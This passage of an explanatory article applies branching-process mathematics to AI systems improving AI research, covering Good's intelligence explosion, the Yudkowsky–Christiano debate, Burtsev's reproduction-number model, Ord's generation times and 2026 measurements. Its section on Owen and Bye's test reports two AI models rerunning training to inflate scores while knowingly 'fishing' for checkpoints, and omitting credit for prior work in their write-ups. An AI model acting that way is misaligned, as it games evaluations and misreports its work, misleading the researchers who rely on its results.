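| 100 | 3 × 10^41 |

The time unit is the average interval between an individual's births. If that interval is a year, a population with room for 100 individuals would typically last many times the present age of the universe, while one with room for 10 would last a few thousand years. These figures assume steady conditions and independent deaths, so a drought or epidemic could end either population much sooner.

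*Sharp asymptotics for the quasi-stationary distribution of birth-and-death processes* (Chazottes, Collet and Méléard, 2014) shows that, for a general class of such models with large K, the size of a population that has not yet died out is approximately normally distributed around the plateau. In the example, the standard deviation is about √K, or 10 for a capacity of 100. An observer would see modest fluctuations and no sign of decline.

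The mean extinction time can remain finite when a population has several types and reproduction depends on the number of individuals of one type, as *A multitype Markovian branching process with one-type population size dependence* (2026) proves.

Crowding can slow growth without producing a plateau. Jagers mentions the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory method for copying DNA, in which growth becomes linear. Suppose that molecules never disappear and that, when there are z of them, each is copied in the next cycle with probability K/(K + z). The expected number of new copies per cycle is zK/(K + z), which approaches K as z increases. With K = 1,000, a million molecules gain about 999 copies in the next cycle, and two million gain about 1,000. The mean number of offspring per molecule, counting the original, stays above one and the population keeps growing, but no longer exponentially.

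## How models of AI improving AI use a threshold at one

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems in research that produces more capable ones. The idea owes much to the statistician I. J. Good, who had studied branching processes in the 1940s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and such machines to design all the later ones.

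The argument includes no assumption about how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose that the first redesign makes a machine 10% better and that each later gain is half as large as the one before. The total improvement then never exceeds about 21%, however many machines follow. If every redesign adds 10%, the total has no limit. When the ratio of each gain to the previous one is constant, the threshold for unlimited improvement is a ratio of one.

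### The comparison with a uranium pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, compared self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). His example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Fermi calculated that the pile's mean offspring number, which physicists call the neutron multiplication factor, would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers.

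With 57 layers in place, the team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. This is how a subcritical population with immigration behaves, and here the immigrants were the few neutrons that uranium keeps releasing by itself. After a final twelve-inch pull, the multiplication factor was 1.0006 and the count kept rising. Yudkowsky stressed that the pile would have behaved very differently at 0.9994.

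He called the analogy with AI inexact because a pile repeats the same reaction, whereas nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. But he thought that if improvements triggered further improvements regularly enough, one could still ask what the AI's "average neutron multiplication factor" was.

The comparison came up again in a written debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that simple models of self-improvement do not behave so smoothly, because there is a "very huge gap" in output between multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. He accepted that mediocre systems would come first, but not that they would come years earlier. He pointed out that an almost critical pile existed only an hour before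 the first critical one.

How sudden the change looks depends on how long a generation lasts, because factors of 0.999 and 1.001 take about 1,000 generations to produce clearly different results. Fermi's pile doubled its neutron intensity every two minutes. At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average, and 1,000 took less than two minutes. If an AI system took six months to produce its successor, 1,000 generations would take 500 years. Yudkowsky was right that the eventual outcomes differ enormously, but the change would be sudden only if generations were very short or the factor soon rose well above one.

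### Christiano's case for gradual change

Christiano expects AI to become steadily more useful for research until it contributes about as much as people do. He thinks it will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, and that doubling its impact might then take about a year. He argued that an AI able to double its capability in ten seconds should have overtaken people earlier, when doubling still took a year. He made the same argument about human culture, which he thinks overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

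Gradual change in this sense can still be quick. Christiano suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He also described how a sudden jump could happen. If people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then started using it, a capable system could make a large difference at once.

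Yudkowsky objected that a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, might prevent the whole field from ever doubling its speed, even if AI was already powerful enough to take off without the field. Christiano replied that he meant the speed of the entire system, including bottlenecks, and that his prediction would be wrong if it never doubled. They also disagreed about whether anybody could measure this speed. Yudkowsky did not know what quantity to plot on the vertical axis of a graph. Christiano proposed the computation needed to perform a fixed task, which falls as the technology improves.

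The existence of a threshold does not settle their disagreement, because a multiplication factor can rise smoothly past 1, with growth barely noticeable at first. Whether the transition would take days or years depends on how quickly the factor continued to rise and how long each generation lasted.

### Fuel and neutrons

Another objection to the comparison is that a pile involves two quantities, fuel and neutrons. The amount and arrangement of the fuel set the multiplication factor for the neutrons. Firing extra neutrons into a subcritical pile raises their number for a while but does not make the pile critical. In the simplest model of self-improvement, the only quantity is capability, which both grows and causes the growth, so nothing in the model corresponds to adding another layer of uranium.

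Fire may be a closer comparison, because it both needs heat to keep burning and produces heat. A spark may go out where a larger flame would spread, so the threshold is a minimum amount of heat. In a Galton–Watson process, more founders make survival more likely but leave the mean offspring number unchanged. A model of self-improvement with a threshold at one therefore has to specify what reproduces and, separately, what determines its number of offspring.

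### Burtsev's reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers a model that does this. It covers a whole research system, including researchers, computers and the process of testing and releasing new models. Burtsev measures capability, x, by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, which resembles Christiano's proposal. The scale is logarithmic, so x rises by 0.69 when all the costs halve.

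Four quantities describe the feedback loop:

1. The gain, a, is the effect of better AI on later research. If x rises by 0.01, research could become about a% faster.
2. The share transmitted, χ, is the part of this gain that survives testing, training and release and actually speeds up research. The transmitted gain is g = χa.
3. The hardening of the research frontier, written h here because σ² already stands for the offspring variance, is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult. If x rises by 0.01, research becomes about h% slower.
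4. The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement in AI begins to speed up research.

Dividing the transmitted gain by the hardening gives the recursive reproduction number:

R_AI = χa/h = g/h.

One of Burtsev's scenarios starts with a gain of 3, a transmitted share of one-half and a hardening of 2. If x rises by 0.01, better AI eventually makes research 1.5% faster, but the harder problems that remain make it 2% slower. R_AI is therefore 1.5/2, or 0.75.

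To see why one is the threshold, suppose that an unexpected discovery puts the system slightly ahead of its normal path. Write ξ for this lead and v for the current speed of progress, dx/dt. For small leads, Burtsev's full model reduces to the linearised equation

dξ/dt = −vh ξ(t) + vg ξ(t − τ).

The first term shrinks the lead, because a system that is further ahead faces harder problems. The second term increases it, because the better AI of τ years ago is now speeding up research. Burtsev proves that the lead fades if R_AI is below one and grows if it is above one. Spending more money or using more computers can increase v, but this does not move the threshold because v multiplies both terms. The delay does not move the threshold either, although a longer delay makes a growing lead grow more slowly.

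Capability keeps rising on both sides of the threshold, whereas a subcritical population dies out. If baseline research productivity is constant and there is no delay, the speed v changes at the relative rate v(g − h), so progress speeds up when R_AI is above one and slows down when it is below one. But acceleration alone does not prove that R_AI is above one, because a growing research budget would also cause it.

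### The same equation for a branching process

Burtsev does not obtain R_AI from a branching process. The following derivation is new here and uses only the linearised equation.

1. Imagine a population of individuals that each die at rate vh. The average lifetime is then 1/(vh).
2. While alive, each individual lays eggs at rate vg. Every egg hatches after a time τ, even if the parent has died by then.
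3. Let M(t) be the expected number of individuals alive at time t. Deaths reduce it at the rate vh M(t). The eggs hatching now come from the individuals that were alive τ ago, so they add vg M(t − τ). Together,

   dM/dt = −vh M(t) + vg M(t − τ).

This is Burtsev's equation with M in place of ξ. An individual produces vg offspring per unit of time for an average of 1/(vh) units of time, so its expected number of offspring is vg/(vh) = g/h = R_AI.

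R_AI is therefore a mean offspring number, and the lead is the expected size of a population. Faster research does not change R_AI because individuals reproduce faster but also die sooner.

The same picture explains how fast a lead grows. Parents lay their eggs at an average age of 1/(vh), and the eggs take a further τ to hatch, so the average generation time is τ + 1/(vh). Near the threshold, the lead should grow at a rate of about

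(R_AI − 1)/(τ + 1/(vh)),

which agrees with Burtsev's own approximation. When research is very fast, lifetimes become so short that τ makes up almost the whole generation time. Burtsev finds that the lead then grows by a factor of R_AI in each period of length τ, and that speeding up research further makes almost no difference.

Burtsev's model matches only the mean of a branching process, which does not determine the chance of extinction. At R_AI = 1.25, a line dies out with probability 0.8 if individuals lay one egg at a time, and with probability about 0.96 if they lay batches of ten at one-tenth of the rate. Both populations satisfy the same equation for M. The model contains no randomness, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

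### Four scenarios for the gain

To show what different gains would do, Burtsev sets x to 0 in 2026 and to 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI research. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across a broad set of tasks, at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. The delay is half a year. Half of the gain takes effect at first, and this share approaches one as capability rises. Hardening is 2/(1 − x), so progress becomes increasingly hard near the limit. He sets the timescale so that AGI arrives in 2050 without feedback, a date he took from expert surveys.

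Only the gain differs between the scenarios. The highest values of R_AI in the table follow from his formulas.

| Scenario | Gain a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary take-off | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
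| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback can have a large effect even when R_AI stays far below one. With a gain of 0.5, R_AI stays below 0.2, but superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback.

Crossing the threshold can also matter very little. With a gain of 3, R_AI is above one only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30. When R_AI peaks, the generation time is about 11 years and a small lead grows by 0.5% a year. Over the whole period above one, the lead grows by less than 2%. Superintelligence arrives 71 years earlier than without feedback, but hardly any of this is due to R_AI exceeding one. With a gain of 2.8, R_AI would stay below one throughout, and the times would be less than a fifth longer.

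In the rapid transition, the gap between AGI and superintelligence is shorter than the half-year delay, so the first AGI arrives too late to contribute to the research that produces superintelligence. Less capable systems supply all of the feedback, so the process differs slightly from the chain that Good described.

In every scenario where R_AI exceeds one, it eventually falls back below one, because the transmitted gain can never be larger than a, while hardening increases without bound as x approaches 1. With a gain of 6, R_AI falls below one at x ≈ 0.67, and with a gain of 15, at x ≈ 0.87. The system keeps the capability it has gained, but further progress slows. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit, which would reduce hardening and might push R_AI above one again. Burtsev therefore considers several separate bursts of self-improvement possible.

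R_AI falls back below one because he assumes that each approach to AI research has a limit, so the fall is not evidence that real research behaves this way. If hardening stayed at 2 and the gain at 3, R_AI would approach 1.5 as the transmitted share approached one, and would never fall back.

Burtsev states that there are no direct empirical estimates of the gain, of how quickly the transmitted share rises, or of how quickly research gets harder. He chose the values to produce different kinds of behaviour, so the years in the table are not forecasts. Even with better data, it might be unclear whether R_AI is above or below one, since gains of 2.8 and 3 differ by only 7%. Shortages of computing power or electricity could also delay both milestones without changing R_AI at a given level of capability.

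### Several laboratories

An improvement made in one laboratory can speed up research in another, through published papers, shared software or researchers who change jobs. Burtsev therefore also treats laboratories as several types of individual, and replaces R_AI with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of reproduction numbers. Burtsev concludes that a research community can be supercritical even when every laboratory would be subcritical by itself, just as two types of individual that would each die out alone can survive together.

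He compares three arrangements. In the first, the laboratories share little, and the leader alone has a reproduction number of exactly one. In the second, all three laboratories have reproduction numbers below one but share a great deal. In the third, competing blocs of countries put more effort into research, but improvements take longer to spread between them.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay in years | Years to first AGI | Years to first superintelligence | Years between them |
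|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

Global competition reaches AGI first, but open exchange reaches superintelligence first. Although open exchange has the lowest research effort and a longer delay than the closed laboratories, sharing more than makes up for both. However, Burtsev chose how strongly the laboratories benefit from one another, so the comparison illustrates how openness could have this effect but does not show that it would in practice.

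### Ord's generation time

Burtsev's delay slows growth without moving the threshold. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, shows that a delay also determines whether capability could become infinite at a finite date. He calls the time taken to go once around the feedback loop the generation time, after the same quantity in population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

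Many models of self-improvement have no delay and take the form dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability and k is a constant. The exponent r also has a threshold at one, but this threshold separates exponential growth from faster growth. A branching population with a mean of 1.25 grows exponentially on average, so its exponent is one even though its mean is above one. The exponent can still cross one at the same point as R_AI, as in Burtsev's model with no delay and constant g and h, where r is 1 + g − h if A measures cost efficiency, e^x.

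If r is above one, the equation gives infinite capability at a finite date. For example, if A starts at 1, k is 1 and r is 2, then A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Ord shows that this result depends on each improvement taking effect instantly.

If each round of improvement instead takes six months and adds A² to A, capability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in two and a half years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true however large the steps become, and even if the rounds get shorter, as long as their length never falls below some fixed minimum, such as one second.

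Ord's theorem gives two conditions for infinite growth at a finite date. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and capability must rise without limit from round to round. He illustrates the first with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Christiano's six months followed by three would also add up to a finite total if the halving never stopped. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not meet the first condition, because their sum is infinite.

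Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but he expects the benefits of these rewrites alone to run out quickly. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while generation times fall, become exponential once they reach a minimum, and finally level off.

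The theorem holds, but Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects the outcome it rules out. A minimum generation time of a few days would satisfy its conditions and still allow extremely rapid change. Ord also points out that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

His warning about scales of measurement applies to R_AI too. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Suppose g and h in Burtsev's model are both 2, so R_AI is 1. Rewriting his equation in terms of e^x instead of x changes R_AI to 2, although the research and its results are the same. Burtsev's threshold therefore depends on his choice of a logarithmic scale, whereas the mean number of offspring in a population of countable individuals requires no such choice.

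## Which branching results carry over to AI improving AI

Branching-process results describe numbers of individuals, so anyone who applies them to AI research must first decide what an individual is. It could be a model generation, a running copy of a model or a single research improvement, and the results carry over differently to each.

### Choosing the individual

If a company repeatedly replaces its best AI model with one better model, treating each model as an individual gives a line in which every individual leaves exactly one offspring, the trivial case that the extinction theorem excludes. Models are the obvious choice of individual because each one helps to build its successor, but their count stays at one whether each model is twice as good as the last or hardly any better. Progress appears only in the models' quality, which is a smooth quantity rather than a count.

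A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and they are easy to count. But the company decides how many to start, within the limit set by the number of chips, so the copies arrive from outside, like immigrants in a branching process, and do not descend from one another. They are also far from independent, because they all have the same weaknesses. The copy would be the right unit for a program that spreads by copying itself, but spreading would not improve the program.

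The individual in the branching process best corresponds to a single research improvement, such as a cheaper way to train a model. Its offspring are the later improvements that would not have been found without it. An improvement has no offspring if nobody builds on it, and may have several if it is a tool that speeds up every experiment.

Treating each improvement as an individual still has difficulties. An improvement often combines several earlier ones, whereas an individual in a Galton–Watson process has only one parent. Splitting the credit among the parents gives the right mean, but offspring counts are then no longer whole numbers. Improvements also differ in size, and it is hard to know what would have happened without a particular one. If a rival would have made the same discovery a month later, the improvement's true effect may be only a month's head start.

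Improvements also differ in type. Ord lists feedback loops that run through chip factories, chip designs, the training of the next model, changes to a model's own weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the software around it. These loops take very different amounts of time. Ord notes that some have no clear generations, unlike infections or fissions, each of which causes a whole number of new ones.

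The table takes a single improvement as the individual.

| Result | What it needs | Does AI research provide it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at one | An average effect of each improvement on the next | Yes, for small changes | Carries over as a local condition on averages |
| Growth as m^n | A constant mean | For a few cycles at most | Holds only until the mean changes |
| Early extinction | Countable, independent lines that start few | For a new idea, but rarely for a laboratory | Plausible for single improvements, weak for a laboratory running many |
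| Finality of extinction | No newcomers | No, because people keep adding ideas | Fails |
| Sharp difference on either side of one | Many generations | Not if a cycle takes months | Appears only in the long run |
| Survivor bias | Lines selected by their success | Yes, in studies of successful programmes | Carries over |

### The threshold is a statement about averages

The formula for expected size does not depend on independence, so the threshold at one survives many complications that invalidate other results.

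An economic model of research that Ord describes is a good test, because it breaks two of the Galton–Watson assumptions. Jones introduced it in 1995. If A is the level of technology and L the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. This is a failure of independence. The exponent β is above zero, because good ideas become harder to find, so the offspring distribution changes over time.

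Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that A measures how efficiently it uses them. Twice the efficiency provides twice the labour, so L is proportional to A and

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

On the logarithmic scale that Burtsev uses, the transmitted gain is λ and the hardening is β, so the reproduction number R_AI is λ/β. With λ = 0.6, for example, R_AI is 1.2 if β is 0.5 and 0.8 if β is 0.75. Duplication and the exhaustion of ideas change the value of R_AI, but the threshold stays at one. Burtsev credits Cunningham and colleagues with independently deriving a closely related threshold from economic elasticities.

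The condition describes the research system only in its present state. Feedback is useful even below the threshold. By the formula for total progeny, if R_AI stays constant at 0.8, an improvement starts a chain that averages five improvements, including the first.

### Growth lasts only while the mean does

The formula m^n assumes that each improvement leads to the same average number of further improvements, m, in every round. For AI, m could rise because better models can take over more of the research, or fall because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI's help to researchers must therefore keep increasing just to maintain a faster pace.

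Suppose that R_AI is 1.2 for five cycles and then falls to 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 over the next five. A small lead grows 2.5-fold in the first five cycles and peaks at about 2.7 times its original size. It stops growing while research is still producing improvements at a good rate. After ten cycles the lead is only 1.4 times its original size, whereas extrapolating from the first five cycles would have predicted 6.2 times.

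Five cycles of data cannot rule out such a fall. Capability keeps rising even when R_AI is below one, so the end of self-amplification may not be obvious at the time.

### Twenty lines and a shared fault

Early extinction requires whole individuals that start in small numbers, so a smooth model such as Burtsev's cannot produce it.

A new research idea meets the requirement fairly well. It starts as one improvement, and the one or two people or AI agents who try to build on it may fail for reasons that have little to do with its merit. Even in a research system well above the threshold, most new ideas could eventually stop producing further improvements. For example, if offspring numbers are Poisson with a mean of 1.15, the line of a single improvement dies out with probability 0.75.

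A laboratory is much less likely to see all its lines of improvement die out because it pursues many ideas at once. With 20 independent improvements of this kind, the chance that every line dies out is about 0.3%. If each line has a 0.5 chance of dying out, as in the running example, the chance that all 20 do is 0.5^20, or about one in a million.

These figures depend heavily on the lines failing independently. Suppose a shared fault ruins every line with probability 0.2, and otherwise each line fails independently with probability 0.5. The risk that all k lines fail is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^k.

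| Number of lines | Risk that all fail, if independent | Risk that all fail, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 3% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 20.0% |

The risk never falls below 20%, however many lines there are. If a laboratory with five lines added fifteen more, its risk would fall only from 22.5% to 20%, whereas halving the probability of the fault would reduce it to 12.8%.

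In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) observed such faults when they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new training method. When the models struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs, so that lucky results made a useless method look better. Records of their reasoning indicate that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model.

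With ten reruns, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. A laboratory that trusted such scores could build all its later work on methods that do nothing. Using models from two companies would not have helped in this case, because both models made the same mistake. Two models on one task are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but they suggest that 0.5^20 is far too optimistic for a laboratory whose lines all depend on similar AI systems.

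The 20% in the example is an assumption. A fault might damage only some of the lines, or people might notice and repair it. The risk of total failure would then be lower, but probably still much higher than one in a million.

### Dead ideas can come back

A surname is gone when its last bearer dies without sons, but research can continue after a line of AI-made improvements ends. An abandoned method remains in papers and old code, and somebody may return to it years later when faster chips or better data make it useful. People also keep contributing new ideas. In the language of branching processes, both are forms of immigration.

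Immigration also makes a subcritical process hard to recognise, because AI can find most of the improvements even when R_AI is below one. Suppose that people contribute ten new ideas per cycle and that each improvement leads to 0.8 further improvements, all found by AI. The total settles at 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 improvements per cycle, of which AI finds 40, or 80%. Without human ideas, the total would fall to about five per cycle within ten cycles.

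To separate immigrants from offspring, a researcher needs to know where each improvement came from, and AI systems do not always report this accurately. Owen and Bye found that the two models barely acknowledged existing work in their write-ups, even where their reasoning showed they had based their methods on it. Anyone who built a family tree from these write-ups would record descendants of human ideas as founders.

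### How many cycles the threshold takes to show

If a lead grows by a factor of R_AI per cycle, its doubling time is the cycle length divided by log₂ R_AI. This applies Ord's general formula for doubling times to the lead.

| R_AI | Cycles to double | Half a year per cycle | One month per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 70 | 35 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.05 | 14 | 7 years | 14 months |
| 1.15 | 5 | 2.5 years | 5 months |
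| 1.5 | 1.7 | 10 months | 7 weeks |
| 2 | 1 | 6 months | 1 month |

Burtsev chose a reproduction number of 1.15 for the network of competing blocs of countries. At half a year per cycle, the lead doubles in about two and a half years. Growth in Burtsev's model with a half-year delay can't be faster than this, because the delay is only part of the generation time. The blocs have a one-year delay, so their lead would take at least five years to double.

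The difference between growth and decline is small at first. If each cycle takes half a year, a 10% lead becomes 13.2% after one year when R_AI is 1.15, and 7.6% when it is 0.87. After three years, the leads are 23% and 4.3%. But if the two values of R_AI are 1.05 and 0.95, the leads after three years are 13.4% and 7.4%, a difference that ordinary variation between research projects could easily hide.

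Shorter cycles would reveal the difference sooner. At 1.15, a lead doubles in five cycles, which would take a few weeks if improvements to the software around a model took effect within days.

### Studying only the programmes that worked

Survivor bias depends on very few assumptions, so it carries over easily. A historian of AI who traced only the methods still in use would overestimate how many further improvements a new method usually leads to, especially for the earliest steps.

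The same bias affects comparisons between people and AI. Owen and Bye measured the two models against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human paper that trains an AI to learn from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO worked, so there was a gain to compare with. The test measures how far the models fell short of a successful human project, but not how they compare with an average one, which may also have failed to improve anything. To make that comparison, researchers would have to list human and AI projects before the projects begin and count the failures in both groups.

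A forecaster who looks only at the most successful company has a similar problem, because that company's recent growth may reflect a high reproduction number, good luck, or both. Pooling data from several companies helps if the sample includes those that fell behind.

### What researchers measured in 2026

Most attempts to measure AI's part in AI research either estimate how fast a whole company is progressing or give AI systems a research task and score the result.

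The most detailed public estimate of a company's progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, training computation and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

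The result depends on which benchmarks and models the calculation includes. According to Lorica, different ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and adding other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. Survivor bias would produce this drop if Anthropic had recently been unusually lucky, but Anthropic may also be making better use of AI. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

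METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74, the result of assigning AI 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The estimate surprised them. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

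Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR saw the material and was free to publish its main conclusions, so the estimate still seems good evidence of a real acceleration, though the exact size of that acceleration is much less certain.

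Results on individual research tasks are less impressive. Owen and Bye gave each of two models 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for time. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Implementing the right idea was therefore an obstacle, as well as finding it. The inflated scores also mean that people have to check everything. In Burtsev's terms, this lowers the transmitted share, because a system that works without supervision may still contribute little if its results fail inspection.

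*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It argues that AI agents make progress on tasks whose success is easy to verify, but that success in much of AI research is harder to verify. This may explain part of the contrast between METR's result and the task tests. A company can speed up by giving AI the work it does well and leaving the rest to people, whereas Owen and Bye's models had to do everything themselves.

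Other projects measure the extent of automation. Epoch AI, the research group that published Owen and Bye's test, divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 according to how far AI automates it. Such ratings can reveal bottlenecks. If people still had to do 10% of the work and took as long over it as before, research could become at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest.

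OpenRSI is building a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve on human methods for training models. One sample task uses more than 18,000 hours of processor time per run. The agents can refine their work repeatedly, but the benchmark scores them against the human method they started from. It therefore measures one step of AI improving AI, and does not test whether an agent trained with the improved method would be better at finding the next improvement.

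### Why a speed-up is not a mean offspring number

A speed-up compares the pace of research with AI to the pace without it, while a mean offspring number, such as R_AI, compares one round of improvements with the next. If an AI tool doubles the speed of research but never gets better, the speed-up is 2 but R_AI is zero, because further improvements in AI do nothing for research. If a first small improvement makes research 1% faster in a system where R_AI is 1.15, the speed-up is only 1.01, but the effect will grow with every cycle.

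The size of a speed-up also depends on what is speeding up. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, calculates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double a company's overall progress:

1. Progress comes partly from more computation and partly from better methods. If computation grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast. If the two had contributed equally before, the factor would be 3. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
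2. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour, because labour counts only by its square root. The range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
3. After several months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are harder to find, so the necessary factor today may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is consistent with this estimate. The same research could therefore have a speed-up of 2, 3 or 10, depending on whether one measures overall progress, methods or labour, and none of these figures is an estimate of R_AI.

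Burtsev's model shows what is missing. If the transmitted gain g is constant and the delay is short enough to ignore, AI multiplies the speed of research by S = e^(gx), where x is the rise in capability since AI began to help. Therefore

g = (ln S)/x.

For a speed-up of 1.7, ln S is 0.53. If the cost of a fixed set of tasks fell by 63% while AI's help built up, x is 1 and g is 0.53. If the cost fell by only 22%, x is 0.25 and g is 2.1. With a hardening of 1, R_AI would equal g, so a speed-up of 1.7 could put R_AI on either side of the threshold of one. A different hardening would change R_AI in both cases.

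METR's report contains some evidence about hardening. Mowshowitz relates that the team observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Low hardening would make an R_AI above one more likely, so the evidence is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it doesn't give a value for R_AI.

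Changes in the speed-up are more informative than its level, but they can also mislead. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the automation of coding by extrapolating the speed-up minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help. One version of the November forecast assumes an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the excess over one rises from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5, in half a year. This factor can't be taken as R_AI, because staff may have been learning to use models they already had, and more chips would let them run more copies. Both would increase the speed-up without any improvement leading to another.

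Progress can be very rapid even if R_AI is not above one. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration from automation, gives a date by the end of 2027.

To measure R_AI directly, researchers would have to follow an improvement into the next round of research. Burtsev argues that existing tests measure parts of the feedback loop but not how a better AI affects the productivity of later AI development.

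An experiment could in principle fill this gap. Pairs of equally good research teams would receive the same chips, and one team in each pair would also receive an improvement that put it 10% ahead. If R_AI were 1.15, the average lead would be about 11.5% one cycle later. But if each team's results varied by five percentage points for other reasons, it would take about 89 pairs to place that average two standard errors above 10%. A company that trains only a few leading models a year cannot run such an experiment on them, so it is more realistic to start with smaller models, which have shorter cycles and are cheaper to train.
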